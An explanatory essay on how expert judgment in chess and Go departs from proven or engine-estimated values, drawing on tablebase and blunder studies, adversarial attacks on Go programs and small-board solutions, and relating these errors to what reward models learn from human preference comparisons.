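# How far expert judgment in chess and Go departs from true value, and what this predicts about reward models

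## True value in chess and Go, and how reward models learn from comparisons

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the quality of a piece of output, such as a chatbot's answer. Human raters compare two answers and pick the better one, and training adjusts the model's scores to fit many thousands of these preference judgments. Developers then train a second AI system to produce output that scores well. Both steps depend on the raters' judgments, some of which are wrong. It is hard to find out how many are wrong, and in which direction, because for most questions nobody has an independent record of which answer was better.

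Chess and Go are unusual because researchers can compare an expert's opinion of a position or move with something close to the truth. Both are two-player games with no chance or hidden information, and computers now play them far better than any person. A computer can prove which moves are best in some chess positions and give estimates well beyond human skill in nearly all others. The errors researchers find in expert opinions are a basis for predicting what a reward model will learn from expert raters.

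### Why every position has a true value

The true value of a position is the result when both sides play perfectly from there. This is a win, a draw or a loss in chess, and a margin in points in Go, where the players count territory at the end. Its existence needs an argument, which the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo gave for chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated his paper into English in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*. Zermelo wanted to know whether the value of a position could be defined purely mathematically, without "subjective-psychological notions" such as a perfect player.

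Zermelo sorted chess positions by what White can force. If White has a way of playing that ends in checkmate whatever Black does, the position is a win for White. If White can't force checkmate but can put off defeat forever whatever Black does, the position is a draw, since Zermelo counted endless play as a draw. If White can do neither, Black can force a win. These three cases cover every position, regardless of how well anyone actually plays. In 1928–29 the Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár put the result in its clear modern form, that every position is winning for one player, winning for the other, or drawn. The same argument applies to Go under rules that forbid repeating an earlier board position, because every game then comes to an end.

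The theorem shows that the value exists but not what it is. Zermelo did not know whether the starting position of chess is a win or a draw, and nobody has settled the question since. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that chess has around 10^43 positions, far too many to work through one by one.

### Tablebases

For chess positions with few pieces, however, the true value can be looked up in a tablebase, a computed table of the proven result of every position with a certain small number of pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) used tablebases to grade human moves. They stress that tablebases are built backward from finished games instead of forward from the position on the board.

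The program starts by listing every position, for a given set of pieces, in which one side is checkmated and has therefore lost. If a player can move into one of those checkmates, the position is a win for that player. If every move gives the opponent a won position, it is a loss. The program repeats these two steps from the newly labeled positions until it can label no more. The remaining positions are draws, because neither side can force mate. King and queen against king, one of the simplest cases, has roughly 40,000 positions, and the side with the queen wins almost all of them within ten moves.

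Captures and pawn promotions determine the order in which the tables must be built. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables have to exist first. A promotion turns a pawn into a queen or another piece, so tables without pawns come before tables with one pawn, which come before tables with two. Under the rules of chess, a player may claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, which makes some theoretical wins impossible to achieve in practice. Anderson and colleagues judged the effect of this rule on their own use of the tables to be negligible.

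As of 2026 the tables are complete for positions of up to seven pieces, counting the two kings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man finished the first free seven-piece set in 2018, and the chess server Lichess put it online, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. The eight-piece tables are only partly done. Lichess' *Op1* describes a table of the eight-piece positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file, so that neither can promote without a capture somewhere. These make up 1.3% of the roughly 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece positions reached in real games. The table includes a position from the ninth game of the 1984 world championship match between Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov. Analysts took some thirty years to conclude that a single bishop move would have saved the draw,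 which can now be confirmed with one lookup in the table.

De Man, posting as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator* (2026), released a program that can in principle compute the rest of the eight-piece set on ordinary hardware, but he did not expect the full set before the end of 2030. He thought the computation looked feasible after a first substantial table took under six hours. He repeatedly named storage as the obstacle, since the complete set would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes and somebody would have to host it.

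### Engine evaluations

Most positions that experts argue about have far more than seven pieces on the board, and the standard of comparison for these is an engine, a program that plays and analyses the game. An engine evaluation is a strong program's estimate of what a position is worth. A chess engine looks ahead through possible continuations, scores the positions it reaches, and works back from those scores by assuming that each side always picks its best option. Its search depth is the number of single moves it has looked ahead. Stockfish 18, which *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) describes as the highest-rated chess engine, examines millions of positions a second and scores them with a neural network.

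Chess engines score positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A score of +100 means an advantage that the engine rates as equal to one extra pawn, though the advantage may come from an exposed king or better-placed pieces. Lichess' *chess-position-evaluations*, a public file of about a billion rows, includes a fifteen-piece endgame that an engine scored at 69 centipawns after searching to depth 46 and examining about 4.2 billion positions. Even after that search, the score does not establish whether the position is a win or a draw.

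Researchers usually grade a move by subtracting the evaluation after it from the evaluation before it, both from the mover's side. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) treat a loss under 10 centipawns as equal to the engine's own choice, 10 to 50 as a minor inaccuracy, 50 to 100 as a noticeable mistake, and far above 100 as a blunder. They call the measure a heuristic. A tablebase allows a sharper definition. Anderson and colleagues count a move as a blunder only if it worsens the true value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. From here on, "blunder" has that meaning in solved positions.

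Centipawns are easier to interpret when converted into winning chances. Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, plotted engine evaluations against actual results in more than 10,000 tournament games, scoring a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. The points fell close to a logistic curve, an S-shape that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so the same loss in centipawns matters more in a level position than in a lopsided one. On the curve they fitted for Stockfish, going from level to 50 centipawns behind lowers a player's expected score by about nine percentage points, while going from 500 ahead to 450 ahead lowers it by about one.

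The Elo rating measures playing strength and rises or falls with a player's results. A gap of d points gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), or about 76% for 200 points and 91% for 400. Most amateurs are rated between 1000 and 2000, and grandmasters (holders of the highest title) are typically above 2500. Generally, fewer than five people are above 2800 at any one time.

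In Go the standard yardstick is KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. It learned by playing against itself, and its neural network has one part that proposes moves and another that estimates the chance of winning from the current position. A tree search then refines both. KataGo also estimates the margin in points, so an analyst can describe a move as losing three points or eight percentage points of winning chance. The unit of search effort is the visit, one pass of the search down the tree of continuations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that the winning-chance part learned to predict whether KataGo would go on to win a game against a copy of itself.

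### How far to trust each yardstick

A tablebase is the most reliable measure of a position's true value, because its verdict is a proof. A deep engine search comes next, and a shallow search is well below it, since a search that stops at ten single moves misses a refutation twelve single moves ahead. Much of the published work on chess experts relies on searches that were deep at the time but look modest now. Regan and colleagues ran Stockfish to depth 19 and estimated that their four engines, at the depths they used, played at around 2700. Over 100,000 of the moves they graded came from players rated 2700 or more. The engines were therefore about as strong as the best players, and some of the apparent errors must be the engine's mistakes rather than the players'. Pleiss and colleagues used a much later version of Stockfish at depth 30.

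Anderson and colleagues point out that even a very deep engine search may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result under best play. Counting the lower-ranked move as a mistake then penalizes the player for a difference in the engine's scores that doesn't affect the result.

The numbers also depend on the engine. Regan and colleagues found that versions of Stockfish gave values about 1.5 times as large as most other programs did for the same positions. A study that counts every loss above 100 centipawns as a blunder would therefore have found more blunders in the same games with Stockfish than with most other programs. The conversion from centipawns to winning chances also varies. Press and Golubev, using Lichess's published formula, equate 75 to 125 centipawns with a 57–61% chance of winning, while the 2014 curve gives roughly 62–71% for the same range. Averages from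 different studies are comparable only if the engine, version and depth match, or if someone has converted the averages to a common scale.

No proof establishes the true value of full-size (19×19) Go. Small boards show how stable a deep search's evaluations are when they can't be checked against a proof. The *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) accompanied a large extension of a computed library of openings for the 9×9 board. After more computation, the great majority of lines previously rated as draws were still rated as draws, but the evaluations of some side variations changed a lot.

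### Trained opponents that beat superhuman Go programs

Those swings are small compared with what Wang and colleagues found. They trained opponents solely to beat KataGo, letting them query its network but not see inside it. The first opponent won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked that trick and trained again. The second opponent won more than 97% of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and still won 72% when KataGo used ten million visits per move. Training the second opponent took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

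These opponents are bad enough at Go that amateurs beat them, but they beat KataGo by steering the game toward positions in which its stones form a large closed ring around a group of enemy stones. KataGo's evaluation does not reflect the danger to the ring until the opponent is one move from capturing all of it. Human experts have learned the method and used it to beat top programs without computer help.

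KataGo's developer responded by adding such positions to its training, and the original attack stopped working. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers against the repaired versions. One attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536, according to *Beyond the Board*, a plainer account of the same work. Another won 56% against the stronger May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the December network becomes superhuman at 64 visits. They also ran nine alternating rounds of attack and defence. The final defender beat nearly every attacker it had faced in training, but a new attacker trained with less than 5% as much compute still won 81% of games against it at 512 visits.

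Changing the network's design only partly helped. Most Go programs had used convolutional networks, which build up a picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, and one suspicion was that this made large rings hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues built a program on a transformer, the design behind large language models, but ring attacks beat it too. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a mixture of the two designs significantly lowered the attacker's average success rate, which had been 70%. KataGo has since moved to stronger transformer networks, as the analysis service AI Sensei notes in *Transformers are here*, so the published win rates all describe older versions.

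Tseng and colleagues think the most likely cause is training by self-play. A program that plays only against itself may never build the rings that would expose its mistake, and so never learn to correct it. That would also explain why the fault is so common. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt among the programs that lose to the same attack. All of them would have confidently misjudged a ring position in the same way, so comparing their evaluations would not have revealed the mistake.

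The attacks probably don't make KataGo much less reliable as a judge of ordinary human games. The attackers had to search for these positions, and against normal opponents the program remains far stronger than any professional. But its evaluations are estimates whose errors are concentrated in particular kinds of position, and we can't tell which kinds from its high average strength.

### What a reward model learns from one comparison

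Suppose a rater reads two answers to the same question, A and B, and prefers A. The reward model currently gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.4. To connect scores with choices, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. (Zermelo had described the idea in 1929, for ranking chess players.) It makes the chance of preferring A depend only on the difference between the scores:

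P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the two scores. The difference rA − rB is 0.8, so the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 69%.

Training then adjusts the scores to make the rater's choice more probable, with larger adjustments for more surprising choices. If the rater picks A, A's score rises and B's falls in proportion to 0.31, the probability the model had given to B. If the rater picks B, the scores move the other way, in proportion to 0.69. Over many raters, these adjustments cancel out once the predicted probability of A equals the share of raters who prefer it. If 90 out of 100 prefer A, the gap between the scores settles near 2.2, the natural logarithm of 90/10. In practice, a neural network computes the scores from the answers, so each comparison also shifts the scores of other answers that resemble A or B, including ones no rater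 saw.

This is the Elo formula in different units. A gap of 1 in reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. One can think of a reward model as assigning each answer a playing strength, in a contest where the raters decide which answer wins.

The formula does not include true value. The score reflects how often raters choose an answer, so it is a good guide to quality only to the extent that they choose well. The proxy error is the gap between the score and the true value. Since the formula fixes only differences between scores, it makes sense to check whether those differences have the right sign. Suppose that in a solved endgame, move A holds the draw and move B wins a pawn but loses the game. If 70 out of 100 players prefer B, the model will learn to score B about 0.85 above A, even though A is the better move.

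Adding raters reduces random error, which varies from one judgment to the next and shrinks when many judgments are averaged, but not systematic error, which pushes judgments in the same direction. Suppose each player's estimate of a move equals its true value plus a shared error of 50 centipawns and an individual error with a typical size of 100. If the individual errors are independent, averaging the estimates of 100 players reduces that part of the error to about 10 centipawns, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of players, but the shared error stays at 50. A habit peculiar to one player counts as random here because other players have different habits, while a habit everyone learned from the same textbooks is systematic. A reward model with plenty of data mostly averages out the random error and learns the systematic error as though it were quality.

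### Why agreement is a poor substitute for accuracy

When people who collect preference judgments can't check them against the truth, they often check whether raters agree. Press and Golubev's study illustrates how little agreement reveals about accuracy. They showed fifteen titled chess masters pairs of explanations for why one position was better than another and asked which explanation was superior. When two masters judged the same pair, they chose the same explanation 63% of the time. If both masters are right with the same probability p, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Setting that equal to 0.63 gives a p of about 75% or about 25%, because two people who are usually wrong agree as often as two people who are usually right. If the errors are not independent, because the masters share training and taste, almost any level of accuracy is consistent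 with 63% agreement.

Agreement among the masters may be some evidence that an explanation is better, but checking this required a measure from outside the panel. Press and Golubev also had an engine-based score for how well the ideas in each explanation carried over to new positions. The masters chose the higher-scoring explanation 61% of the time overall and 78% of the time on questions where they all agreed. The second figure comes from 71 responses, with a 95% interval of 53% to 95%, so the increase is suggestive at best.

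Solved positions provide an exact measure that is independent of players' judgment. The tablebase gives the result after each legal move, so a researcher can count how often players chose a move that kept the true value. The most common positions occur thousands of times in the game databases that Anderson and colleagues used, so a researcher can also see how the wrong choices in a single position are distributed. Pooling players' choices will recover the truth if most players find a right move and the wrong choices scatter over many different moves, because the error then behaves like random error. But pooling will entrench the error if most players choose the same losing move. The measure is coarse, because it counts two drawing moves as equal even when one is much harder for a fallible opponent to answer.

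## Expert verdicts and moves in fully solved positions

Chess writers published verdicts on endgames long before anyone could check them. Tablebases now let researchers compare those verdicts, and millions of moves from real games, with proven results. Nobody can build such tables for a full-size Go board, but programs have solved some very small boards, and mathematicians can calculate exact values for certain positions near the end of a full-size game.

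### Two bishops against a knight

A king and two bishops generally beat a king and knight, but players long believed that the defender could draw by putting the king and knight in a corner, in a formation that the bishops seem unable to break. Next Chess Move's *Rewrite KBBKN endgame*, a note on a change to Stockfish's code, describes one such position that players considered a draw for over a hundred years. Tablebases show that White wins it in 45 moves. White needs several moves to force the king out of the corner, and must then play precisely to stop Black from rebuilding the formation in another one. Winning this endgame can take up to 66 moves, so a defender who keeps the knight for fifty moves can still claim a draw in some lost positions.

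The error was systematic because players had learned the verdict from the same tradition. Some experts doubted it. The grandmaster Jonathan Speelman listed the position in 1981 as unresolved but "probably a draw", and his doubt was the most accurate part of his verdict. A rater who has to choose between "win" and "draw" can't express that doubt.

### Composed chess studies

A chess study is a composed position with an instruction, such as "White to play and win", and a solution that should be essentially unique. Composers can analyse for as long as they like before publishing, so a study is a more considered judgment than a move in a game. In *Data-mining chess databases*, Bleicher, Haworth and van der Heijden (2010) checked 76,132 studies against tablebases. The main solution reaches a position with six or fewer pieces in 45,392 of them. In 3,068 of those, or 6.8%, the tablebase contradicted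 the composer's claim at some point in the solution. About half of these flaws were new discoveries. In a related article, *Endgame table testing of studies*, van der Heijden, Bleicher and Haworth (2010) found faults in about 1,500 studies where White is supposed to draw, including 700 that nobody had faulted before.

The 6.8% figure is only a rough estimate of how often composers were wrong. Haworth, van der Heijden and Bleicher point out in *The Data-mining of Studies Database HHdbIV* that some studies failed because somebody had entered the wrong claim in the database. On the other hand, the check covered only main-line positions with six or fewer pieces, so it missed any mistake in a side variation or earlier in the solution.

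Some of the errors are large. In a 1908 study by G. Petenyi, White was supposed to win, but Black wins. In a 1947 study by V. Villani, Black's pawn reaches the last row and can become a queen, rook, bishop or knight. Villani thought that a queen would lose and gave the knight as Black's best try. The tablebase shows that only the knight loses and the other three draw. I. Borisenko's study, which won third prize in a 2003 competition, has the correct verdict, but its sixteen-move solution is unsound because Borisenko, and apparently the judges, overlooked a checkmate on the fourteenth move.

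At least in studies where White is supposed to win, a wrong verdict always overrates White's position, because no result is better than a win. Selection makes this bias worse. Composers look through many ideas and publish those whose analysis gives a surprising win. An oversight that creates a false win can therefore get into print, while one that hides a real win usually leads the composer to drop the idea, so the published errors would favor White even if composers' oversights were random. Whenever somebody picks the best of many options using an imperfect score, the choice similarly favors options that the score overrates.

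Later experts sometimes miss such errors even when the refutation is in print. Chess Mail's *Knight versus Bishop* describes a 1913 study by F. Hey in which White was supposed to win. A 1988 book of endgame tests by August Livshits and Speelman repeated the claim. The Soviet grandmaster Yuri Averbakh had matched each square available to one king with the square the other king must occupy in reply, and found that Black can draw. The tablebase agrees with Averbakh. Human analysis can therefore find the true result in difficult positions, but published opinions on this one were split between Averbakh's result and a copied mistake.

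Refutations can be wrong too. Marc Bourzutschky used eight-piece tablebases to look for flaws, which composers call "cooks", in studies with more material. ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* reports that one of the published refutations was mistaken.

### Go on small boards

On a small enough Go board, a program can prove the value of the empty board. *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (Van der Werf and Winands, 2009) did this for most boards with up to 30 intersections. For each board, one search proved that Black, who plays first, could win by at least a given margin, and a second proved that White could prevent anything better. If Black could take the whole board, the first search was enough.

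They then compared their results with values that human analysts had published and found four boards on which the analysts were wrong. The table gives Black's winning margin in points.

| Board | Published human value | Proved value |
|---|---|---|
| 3×7 | 5 | 21 |
| 4×6 | 1 | 8 |
| 4×7 | 4 | 28 |
| 5×6 | 0 or 2 | 4 |

Ted Drange, who had published values for all four boards, went through the differences with van der Werf by email, and they confirmed the computer's results.

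On the 3×7 board, the analysts stopped too early. The program also finds a five-point win fairly quickly, after looking 23 moves ahead, but it finds nothing better until it looks 39 moves ahead, when the margin jumps to 21. An analyst who checked the five-point answer several moves deeper would have found nothing wrong with it. On the other three boards, the analysts overlooked a strong early move for Black.

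All four human values were too low, but this is weaker evidence of a systematic bias against the first player than it seems. On the 3×7 and 4×7 boards, the correct value is the largest possible margin, so any error had to be an underestimate. The missed moves on 4×6 and 4×7 are also very similar, so those two errors probably share a cause.

Huang (2015) reported in *7x7 Go is weakly solved* that the Chinese professional Li Zhe had worked out a solution for the 7×7 board in which Black wins by 9 points under Japanese rules. Van der Werf replied that this seemed consistent with human solutions going back to 1989. In slides for a later keynote, Li (2023) rated the 7×7 board harder than any life-and-death problem (a puzzle in which a player must save or kill a group of stones).

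The 9-point answer was probably one point too high under Japanese rules, which count surrounded territory and captured stones. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) puts the margin at 8. The difference comes from move 12, a cut that offers Black a stone. If Black captures it, White gets a new threat elsewhere on the board. If Black resists, a very complicated fight follows. Published solutions missed the point of this cut for decades, so most analysts rejected the opening that leads to it. Under Chinese rules, which count surrounded territory and the stones on the board, the new line only equals the old ones, and the human answer of 9 still appears to be correct.

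A program had found the critical moves by 2011. Researchers published its analysis without recording which player moved last, which usually accounts for the difference between Japanese and Chinese scores, so they did not notice that White had gained a point. Here the analysts had overrated Black, the opposite of their error on the rectangular boards. In both cases they overlooked a strong move and underrated the player who had it. KataGo's result is also not a proof, and its developers say the program may still be missing something.

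### Late endgames on a full-size board

Near the end of a Go game, the board usually divides into separate regions. A move in one region does not affect the score in another, but the players still have to decide where to move first. Suppose region A is worth 1 point to Black if Black plays there first and nothing if White does. Region B is worth nothing if Black plays there first and 2 points to White if White does. If Black starts with B, White takes A and neither player scores. If Black starts with A, White takes B and Black ends up a point behind.

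The choice is harder when each region needs several moves. Müller and Gasser (1996), in *Experiments in Computer Go Endgames*, work through a position with seven regions. In one of them, Black can secure 5 points by playing first, 4 after one White move there, 3 after two, 2 after three and none after four. Each player has to weigh the points at stake in a region against the chance to move first somewhere else. Müller and Gasser write that these trade-offs can be too complex even for professionals.

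The mathematicians David Wolfe and Elwyn Berlekamp developed a way to calculate the best move exactly in Go endgames. They turn each region of the board into a mathematical object, simplify it, and add the objects together, which avoids searching the whole board. The basic theory does not cover ko, a situation in which the players could keep recapturing single stones. According to the publisher, their book *Mathematical Go* includes solutions to real endgame problems that had stumped professionals. Its subtitle, *Chilling Gets the Last Point*, reflects how little is usually at stake.

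Berlekamp tested the theory by playing against professionals. Sanders writes in an obituary that Berlekamp challenged a top Japanese player to a series of endgames and won seven in a row, playing both Black and White. Rappaport (1993) adds in a doctoral dissertation, *Mathematical Go*, that Berlekamp called himself a weak player and repeatedly beat professionals from either side of such positions. Neither account describes a controlled experiment, and Berlekamp chose the positions. His wins therefore show that professional intuition can fail in endgames of this type, but not how often it fails in ordinary games.

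People had also assumed that Marvin and Softwari, the leading programs for the board game awari, played almost perfectly. After solving the game, researchers found that the programs had chosen a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time, respectively, as *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts.

### How often players blunder

Overturned verdicts are a biased sample, because people report the surprising ones. Complete records of games give a better idea of how often experts go wrong. Bleicher and colleagues checked a database of about 4.5 million chess games played between 1560 and 2009, of which some 266,000 reached a position with six or fewer pieces. In 87.5% of these games, neither player blundered from then on, often because the result was already clear. Players also missed 1,914 chances to checkmate in one move.

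Anderson and colleagues studied the individual moves in around 200 million games from the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play online, and around a million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They extracted every position with six or fewer pieces, except those that the player to move had already lost, since no move can make a lost position worse. This left 24.6 million amateur moves and 880,000 elite ones. For the amateurs, they concentrated on games in which each side had three minutes for the whole game.

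Their main measure of difficulty is the blunder potential, the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a player has 20 legal moves and 10 of them worsen the result, the blunder potential is 0.5, and somebody moving at random would blunder half the time. Real players do much better, and their blunder rate rises with blunder potential in a very regular way. A simple model fits the curves quite well. It assumes that a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. If β is the blunder potential, then

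blunder rate = β / (c − (c − 1)β)

The best fit for c is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the elite players. For an amateur in the position with 20 moves, the ten safe moves have a combined weight of 150 and the ten blunders a combined weight of 10, so the model predicts a blunder rate of 10 in 160, or about 6%. The table gives the model's predictions for three levels of difficulty.

| Blunder potential | Amateurs (c = 15) | Elite players (c = 100) |
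|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

This model closely resembles Bradley–Terry. If every safe move has one score and every blunder another, a weight of 15 corresponds to a gap of 2.7 between the scores, and a weight of 100 to a gap of 4.6. In Elo terms, the gap is about 470 points for the amateurs and 800 for the elite players. If players followed the model in every position, a reward model trained on their choices would learn to score every safe move above every blunder. Amateurs would be adequate raters, because their errors would be random.

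The curve is an average over many positions, however, and a single position can look different. Suppose ten moves hold a draw and one tempting move loses. If 40% of players choose the losing move and the rest divide evenly among the others, each safe move gets 6%. Most players chose correctly, but the losing move is by far the most popular and would get the highest score. So a low blunder rate does not guarantee that a reward model will rank the moves correctly, because the correct choices may be spread over many moves.

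### Difficulty, skill and time

Stronger players blunder less on average, and the benefit of skill is proportionally about the same at every level of difficulty. But small changes in difficulty affect the blunder rate more than large changes in skill. In the amateur games, raising the blunder potential by 0.2 increased the blunder rate by more than replacing a player rated 1800 with one rated 1200. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 1800 is expected to score about 97% against one rated 1200. Players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

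The time left on the clock mattered even less until the last few seconds. The amateurs' blunder rate barely changed until about ten seconds remained, and then rose sharply. Players rated 1500–1599 blundered less often with 8 to 12 seconds left than with over a minute left in positions whose blunder potential was 0.2 higher. Extra time helped stronger players more than weaker ones. Players who spent longer on a move were more likely to blunder, even in the same position, probably because people think longer when they don't know what to do.

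Anderson and colleagues also tested how well each factor could predict blunders. They built a set of 600,000 amateur moves, half of them blunders, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The program's accuracy depended on what information it had:

| Information | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Time left | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty | 75% |
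| Difficulty, ratings and time | 75% |

Ratings and time added nothing once the program had the measures of difficulty. In the elite games, difficulty alone gave 77%.

Skill still matters despite these figures. Difficulty could have a large effect because the positions ranged from nearly harmless ones to ones with a single safe move. When Anderson and colleagues held the position fixed, using 25 positions with over 500 blunders each, the player's rating predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, and time predicted them with 54%. They compare this with baseball, where a player's batting average explains very little of any one at-bat, but a small advantage adds up over a season. A small advantage on each move also adds up over a chess game, and it would add up over the thousands of comparisons used to train a reward model.

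Players were not especially good at recognizing difficulty. Anderson and colleagues posted a quiz on two chess forums. Each question showed two positions from real games, with the players' ratings and remaining time, and asked in which one White had blundered. The 720 participants gave about 6,000 answers and were right 69% of the time. The program was right 79% of the time on the same kind of question, and nearly all of its accuracy came from the blunder potential. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the participants, who had to judge the danger by eye, while the program needed a tablebase to calculate the blunder potential.

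In positions with only one safe move, players also blundered more often when the mistake was hard for the opponent to punish. This makes sense, because a player who can't see the refutation has no reason to avoid the move. It also suggests that players share many of these errors, since a refutation that is hard for one player to see is probably hard for others. The pattern reversed in positions where only one move was a blunder, and Anderson and colleagues could not explain why.

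### Positions in which stronger players blunder more

For each position that came up often enough, Anderson and colleagues plotted the blunder rate against player rating. They expected the rate to fall as ratings rose, and in many positions it did. In several of the most common positions it stayed about the same, and in several others, which they call "skill-anomalous", it rose.

In each of the paper's examples, the player to move has a forced win, and so little material is left that the worst possible result is a draw. Strong players sometimes take a risk on purpose, but that can't explain these examples, because giving up the win gains nothing later in the game.

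Stronger players may have learned a rule that works in most endgames but fails in these, which would be a systematic error that grows with training. Or they may face different circumstances, such as having less time left when they reach the position, or playing it with little thought because it looks trivially won. To distinguish these explanations, one could compare players with equal time on the clock and check whether the stronger players' blunders concentrate on one tempting move. Anderson and colleagues do not report either analysis for these positions.

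The paper shows only a selection of frequent positions, so we can't tell from it how common the anomaly is. Whatever its cause, where it occurs, recruiting better players would make a reward model's training data worse, because more of their choices would be the blunder.

### From moves to judgments

A move is only indirect evidence of what a player thinks. A player with three seconds left may make a move that they would reject if asked about it, and online players sometimes drop a piece on the wrong square. Game records also contain errors. Players may signal an agreed result by putting their kings in the center of an electronic board, which can record this as a move. Bleicher and colleagues cite a 2010 game between Alexander Onischuk and Maxim Rodshtein in which Rodshtein appears to play a losing king move just before agreeing to a draw.

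Agreed draws and resignations are closer to stated judgments, because a player who resigns is saying that the position is lost. In 7,339 of the 266,000 games, or 2.8%, the recorded result differed from the true value of the final position. Bleicher and colleagues attribute these cases to unnecessary resignations, generous draws and transcription errors, but do not count them separately. The percentage is therefore an imprecise measure of how often players misjudge a final position. Players may also accept a draw in a won position because they are tired or because of the tournament standings.

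Scoring positions only as wins, draws or losses creates other problems. One of the games that Bleicher and colleagues checked, between Sergey Karjakin and Alexei Shirov in 2007, reached a theoretically won position 209 moves from checkmate but ended in a draw. A tablebase that ignores the fifty-move rule counts this as a lost half-point, although no human could be expected to find such a win.

The scale also ignores how hard a move is to answer, and counting the moves to checkmate does not fully solve this. Haworth and colleagues describe an endgame in which the defence that delays checkmate longest lets White capture a pawn and, in practice, win at once. A more natural king move loses one move sooner but requires White to find the right plan.

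Finally, the blunder rates and values of c from positions with six or fewer pieces may not carry over to middlegames. Players can calculate many of these small positions to the end or remember the correct method from a book. In a middlegame with 25 pieces, they have to weigh king safety, pawn structure and activity against each other, and they can rarely check the answer. Raters' judgments of a chatbot's answers are more like these middlegame judgments.

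## Experiments that ask players to judge a position or move

An experiment can ask players to judge a move without playing it, which makes their task more like a rater's. In *Complexity and Satisficing*, Salant and Spenkuch (2024) asked 3,966 online chess players to judge moves and graded the answers with tablebases. They also analysed 227 million moves from real games. Other researchers have asked players to evaluate middlegame positions, or have varied how long players had to find a move.

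### Judging single moves in endgames

Each participant saw 25 endgame positions from real Lichess games, each with one legal move highlighted, and had to say whether that move was winning, drawing or losing. The time limit varied at random between 5 and 45 seconds. Participants knew that the three answers were equally likely. Every correct answer earned a ticket in a raffle for gift cards.

Participants gave the wrong answer 37% of the time, compared with 67% for pure guessing. They misjudged 31% of the winning and losing moves, which implies that they misjudged about 49% of the drawing ones.

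These rates are far higher than the blunder rates in real games. In the Lichess games that Salant and Spenkuch analysed, experienced players blundered on only 6% of their moves in positions they could win. Much of the difference probably comes from the task. On average, three-quarters of the legal moves in those positions kept the win, and a player only had to find one that they understood. Participants in the experiment had to judge whichever move appeared on the screen, however obscure. A rater also has to judge answers that somebody else chose, so blunder rates from games probably understate how often a rater of the same skill would be wrong.

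Salant and Spenkuch expected complex moves to be harder to judge, and measured complexity in two ways. The first is the number of moves until checkmate if the winning side mates as quickly as possible and the losing side resists as long as possible. They call this depth, but "distance to mate" avoids confusion with an engine's search depth. The second, width, is the number of legal replies the opponent has. Drawing moves have a width but no distance to mate.

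The error rate rose by 6.2 percentage points for every ten additional moves to mate. Since the distances to mate were spread roughly evenly from 0 to 50, this corresponds to an error rate of about 15% at the shortest distances and 47% at the longest. The effect was larger, at 10.7 points, between moves by the same piece in the same position, so it does not arise only because long wins occur in more confusing positions.

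Width mattered less, with ten additional replies raising the error rate by 3.7 points. The increase was only 2.3 points without the moves that end the game at once, which leave no replies and are easy to judge. Among participants with Lichess accounts, width had no reliable effect in comparisons of moves by the same piece when distance to mate was held constant.

Even distance to mate accounts for only about 4% of the variation in whether an individual answer was right. Error clearly rises with complexity, but these two measures capture little of what makes a move hard to judge.

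### Noise that grows with complexity

In Salant and Spenkuch's model, a player forms an impression of a move that equals its true value plus noise, and the noise is larger for more complex moves. The simplest version is

perceived value = true value + σ × e

where σ is the move's complexity and e is a random number from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The general version does not need a bell curve. It only requires that better moves look better on average, that overestimates and underestimates of the same size are equally likely, and that large errors are no more common than small ones.

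For example, let a winning move be worth 1, a drawing move 0 and a losing move −1. Suppose a player calls a move winning if it seems worth more than 0.5, losing if it seems worth less than −0.5, and drawing otherwise. If σ is 0.5, the player misjudges 16% of winning moves and 32% of drawing ones. If σ is 1, the figures are 31% and 62%. The player misjudges drawing moves twice as often because they can rate a drawing move either too high or too low.

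The second case matches the experiment's 31% for winning and losing moves, but it gives 62% for drawing moves, well above the actual 49%. The difference may be because participants tended to answer "draw" when unsure. This would be a systematic bias toward the middle of the scale, and it would reduce errors on drawing moves and add errors on the others.

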